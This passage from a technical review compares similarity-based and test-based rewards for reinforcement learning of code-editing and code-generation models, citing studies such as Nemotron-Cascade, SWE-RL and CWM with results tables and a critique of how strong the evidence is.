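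Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, compared two ways of measuring similarity for Nvidia's models. They avoided tests because running many isolated copies of software projects had limited earlier work to about 10,000 training tasks. Their reward has four cases:

- 1 if the patch matches the developer's exactly
- 0 if the model returns the original code unchanged
- −1 if a program can't parse the patch
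- a similarity score in all other cases

The second case deals directly with the copy baseline. Two measures were tried for the last case, lexical similarity and semantic similarity. Lexical similarity compares the text of the patches, as *SWE-RL* does. For semantic similarity, another language model, Kimi-Dev-72B, is asked whether the two patches mean the same thing, and the reward is the probability it gives to "yes".

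They also tried each version with reward shaping, which here means setting any similarity below 0.5 to zero. Suppose three attempts have similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Without shaping, GRPO gives the last an advantage of +1.2 and the first −1.2, although none of the three is very similar to the reference and the first may be a correct fix written differently. With shaping, all three rewards are zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

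They trained a 14-billion-parameter model under each condition and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. In one setting it received the files that needed changing, and in the other it received four files that a search had found. The table gives the average share of issues solved over four attempts:

| Reward | Correct files given | Files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7% | 38.8% |
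| Lexical | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Lexical, shaped | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Semantic | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Semantic, shaped | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that lexical similarity below 0.5 gives unreliable guidance, because shaping helped when applied to the lexical reward but not the semantic one. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak, since shaping added only 0.2 and 0.4 points, or 4 and 8 more successes in 2,000 attempts. The share of issues solved at least once in four attempts also rose, by 1.0 and 1.2 points, but those figures come from the same attempts and so are not independent evidence.

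Semantic similarity also has only a small lead over lexical similarity. With shaping, the lexical reward achieved at least 80% of the improvement of the best semantic reward, without needing a 72-billion-parameter model to score every patch. Zeng and colleagues found a much larger gap between string matching and a learned reward, possibly because their reward model learned to score patches for correctness, while Kimi-Dev scored them for similarity to the developer's patch.

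Wang and colleagues chose the unshaped semantic reward for their released models. This stage of training raised the three models' results on SWE-bench Verified by 3.5 to 5.6 points, but it also trained them to handle longer inputs, so the gain can't all be credited to the reward. The successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also uses a language model to judge repairs, because most of its training tasks have no environment for running tests. Its solve rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%. Its training excludes any task on which no attempt scores above 0.5, because such tasks caused instability.

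### Similarity and test rewards for code written from scratch

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared rewards based on text similarity with rewards based on tests under the same conditions, though their models wrote code from a description instead of editing existing code. The researchers trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard Python problems. Two of the models write code from left to right, and the other two are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps.

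Each model trained separately with five rewards:

- **Format:** 1 if the answer contains code that a program can extract.
- **Syntax:** 1 if the code parses.
- **Static checking:** the score from Pylint, which looks for likely errors and poor style without running the code.
- **Similarity:** 30% from matching runs of one to three tokens and 70% from matching features of the syntax tree, both compared with a reference solution.
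- **Execution:** the share of tests that the code passes.

They then measured pass rates on five test sets, which gives 20 combinations of model and test set. Counts and averages calculated from their results are:

| Reward | Combinations that improved | Average change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 6 of 20 | −1.2 points |
| Syntax | 6 of 20 | −2.2 points |
| Similarity | 9 of 20 | −0.8 points |
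| Static checking | 15 of 20 | +0.9 points |
| Execution | 12 of 20 | +0.2 points |

Training with the similarity reward gave worse results than no further training. The execution reward's average benefit was small because it made DiffuCoder, one of the diffusion models, worse on three test sets. For the two left-to-right models, the execution reward raised pass rates by 1.0 point on average, while the similarity reward lowered them by 0.4. The execution reward also roughly doubled these two models' training time compared with the format and syntax rewards, while the similarity reward added little.

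The differences are small. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, two of the five test sets are extended versions of two others, and all runs used the same random seed. The results are enough to cast doubt on similarity as a reward for writing code from scratch, but they are not enough to rank all five rewards.

The difficulty of the training problems may matter too. Qwen2.5-Coder passed 88.4% of HumanEval problems before training. After Ouyang and colleagues trained it with the similarity reward, it passed 90.9% when the training problems were easy, 89.0% when they were medium and 86.6% when they were hard. They suggest that on harder problems, code that resembles the reference is more likely to be wrong.

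The result probably doesn't apply directly to edits, because edit similarity followed test results much more closely on HumanEvalFix than on code written from scratch. A similarity reward is therefore more likely to work for repairs.

### Similarity as a replacement for tests or a supplement

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) recommends test results as the main reward for fixing issues when tests are available, with similarity as a supplement. It gives similarity a larger role where code is incomplete or hard to test. Existing systems fit that division. The *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) rewards security fixes for BLEU, syntax-tree, control-flow and data-flow similarity, a mixture close to CodeBLEU. *NES* (2025), which suggests a programmer's next edit, gives the highest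 reward for an exact match and partial credit for a similar edit.

*SWE-RL* improved a model's ability to pass tests with a reward that measured text overlap and ran no code, and it could use millions of changes that nobody had set up for testing. This is better evidence for comparing patches than for using BLEU, chrF or CodeBLEU on whole programs. It also doesn't show that similarity can reliably judge a single edit, since training can benefit from a signal that is right only somewhat more often than wrong.

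A similarity reward might also discourage over-editing, because every unnecessary line makes a patch less like the developer's. None of these studies measured that.

None of them made the most important comparison either, which is to train the same model on the same edit tasks once with similarity alone and once with test results alone. Wang and colleagues compare their 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 43.1% on SWE-bench Verified, with DeepSWE-32B, which learned from test runs and scored 42.2%. But the two models differ in base model, training data and the way they work through an issue, so their similar scores are weak evidence about how the rewards compare.

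*CWM* (2025), which describes an open model for research on code, uses both test results and text similarity as training signals. A patch gets 1 if it passes all the hidden tests, regardless of its similarity to the developer's patch. A failing patch gets 0 if that similarity is above 0.5, and −1 otherwise. Using similarity this way helped in an early experiment, and it lets the model learn from issues that it can't yet solve. For `grade_shares`, the correct `elif not score < pass_mark:` would get 1, while the two faulty edits that resemble the reference more closely would get 0.
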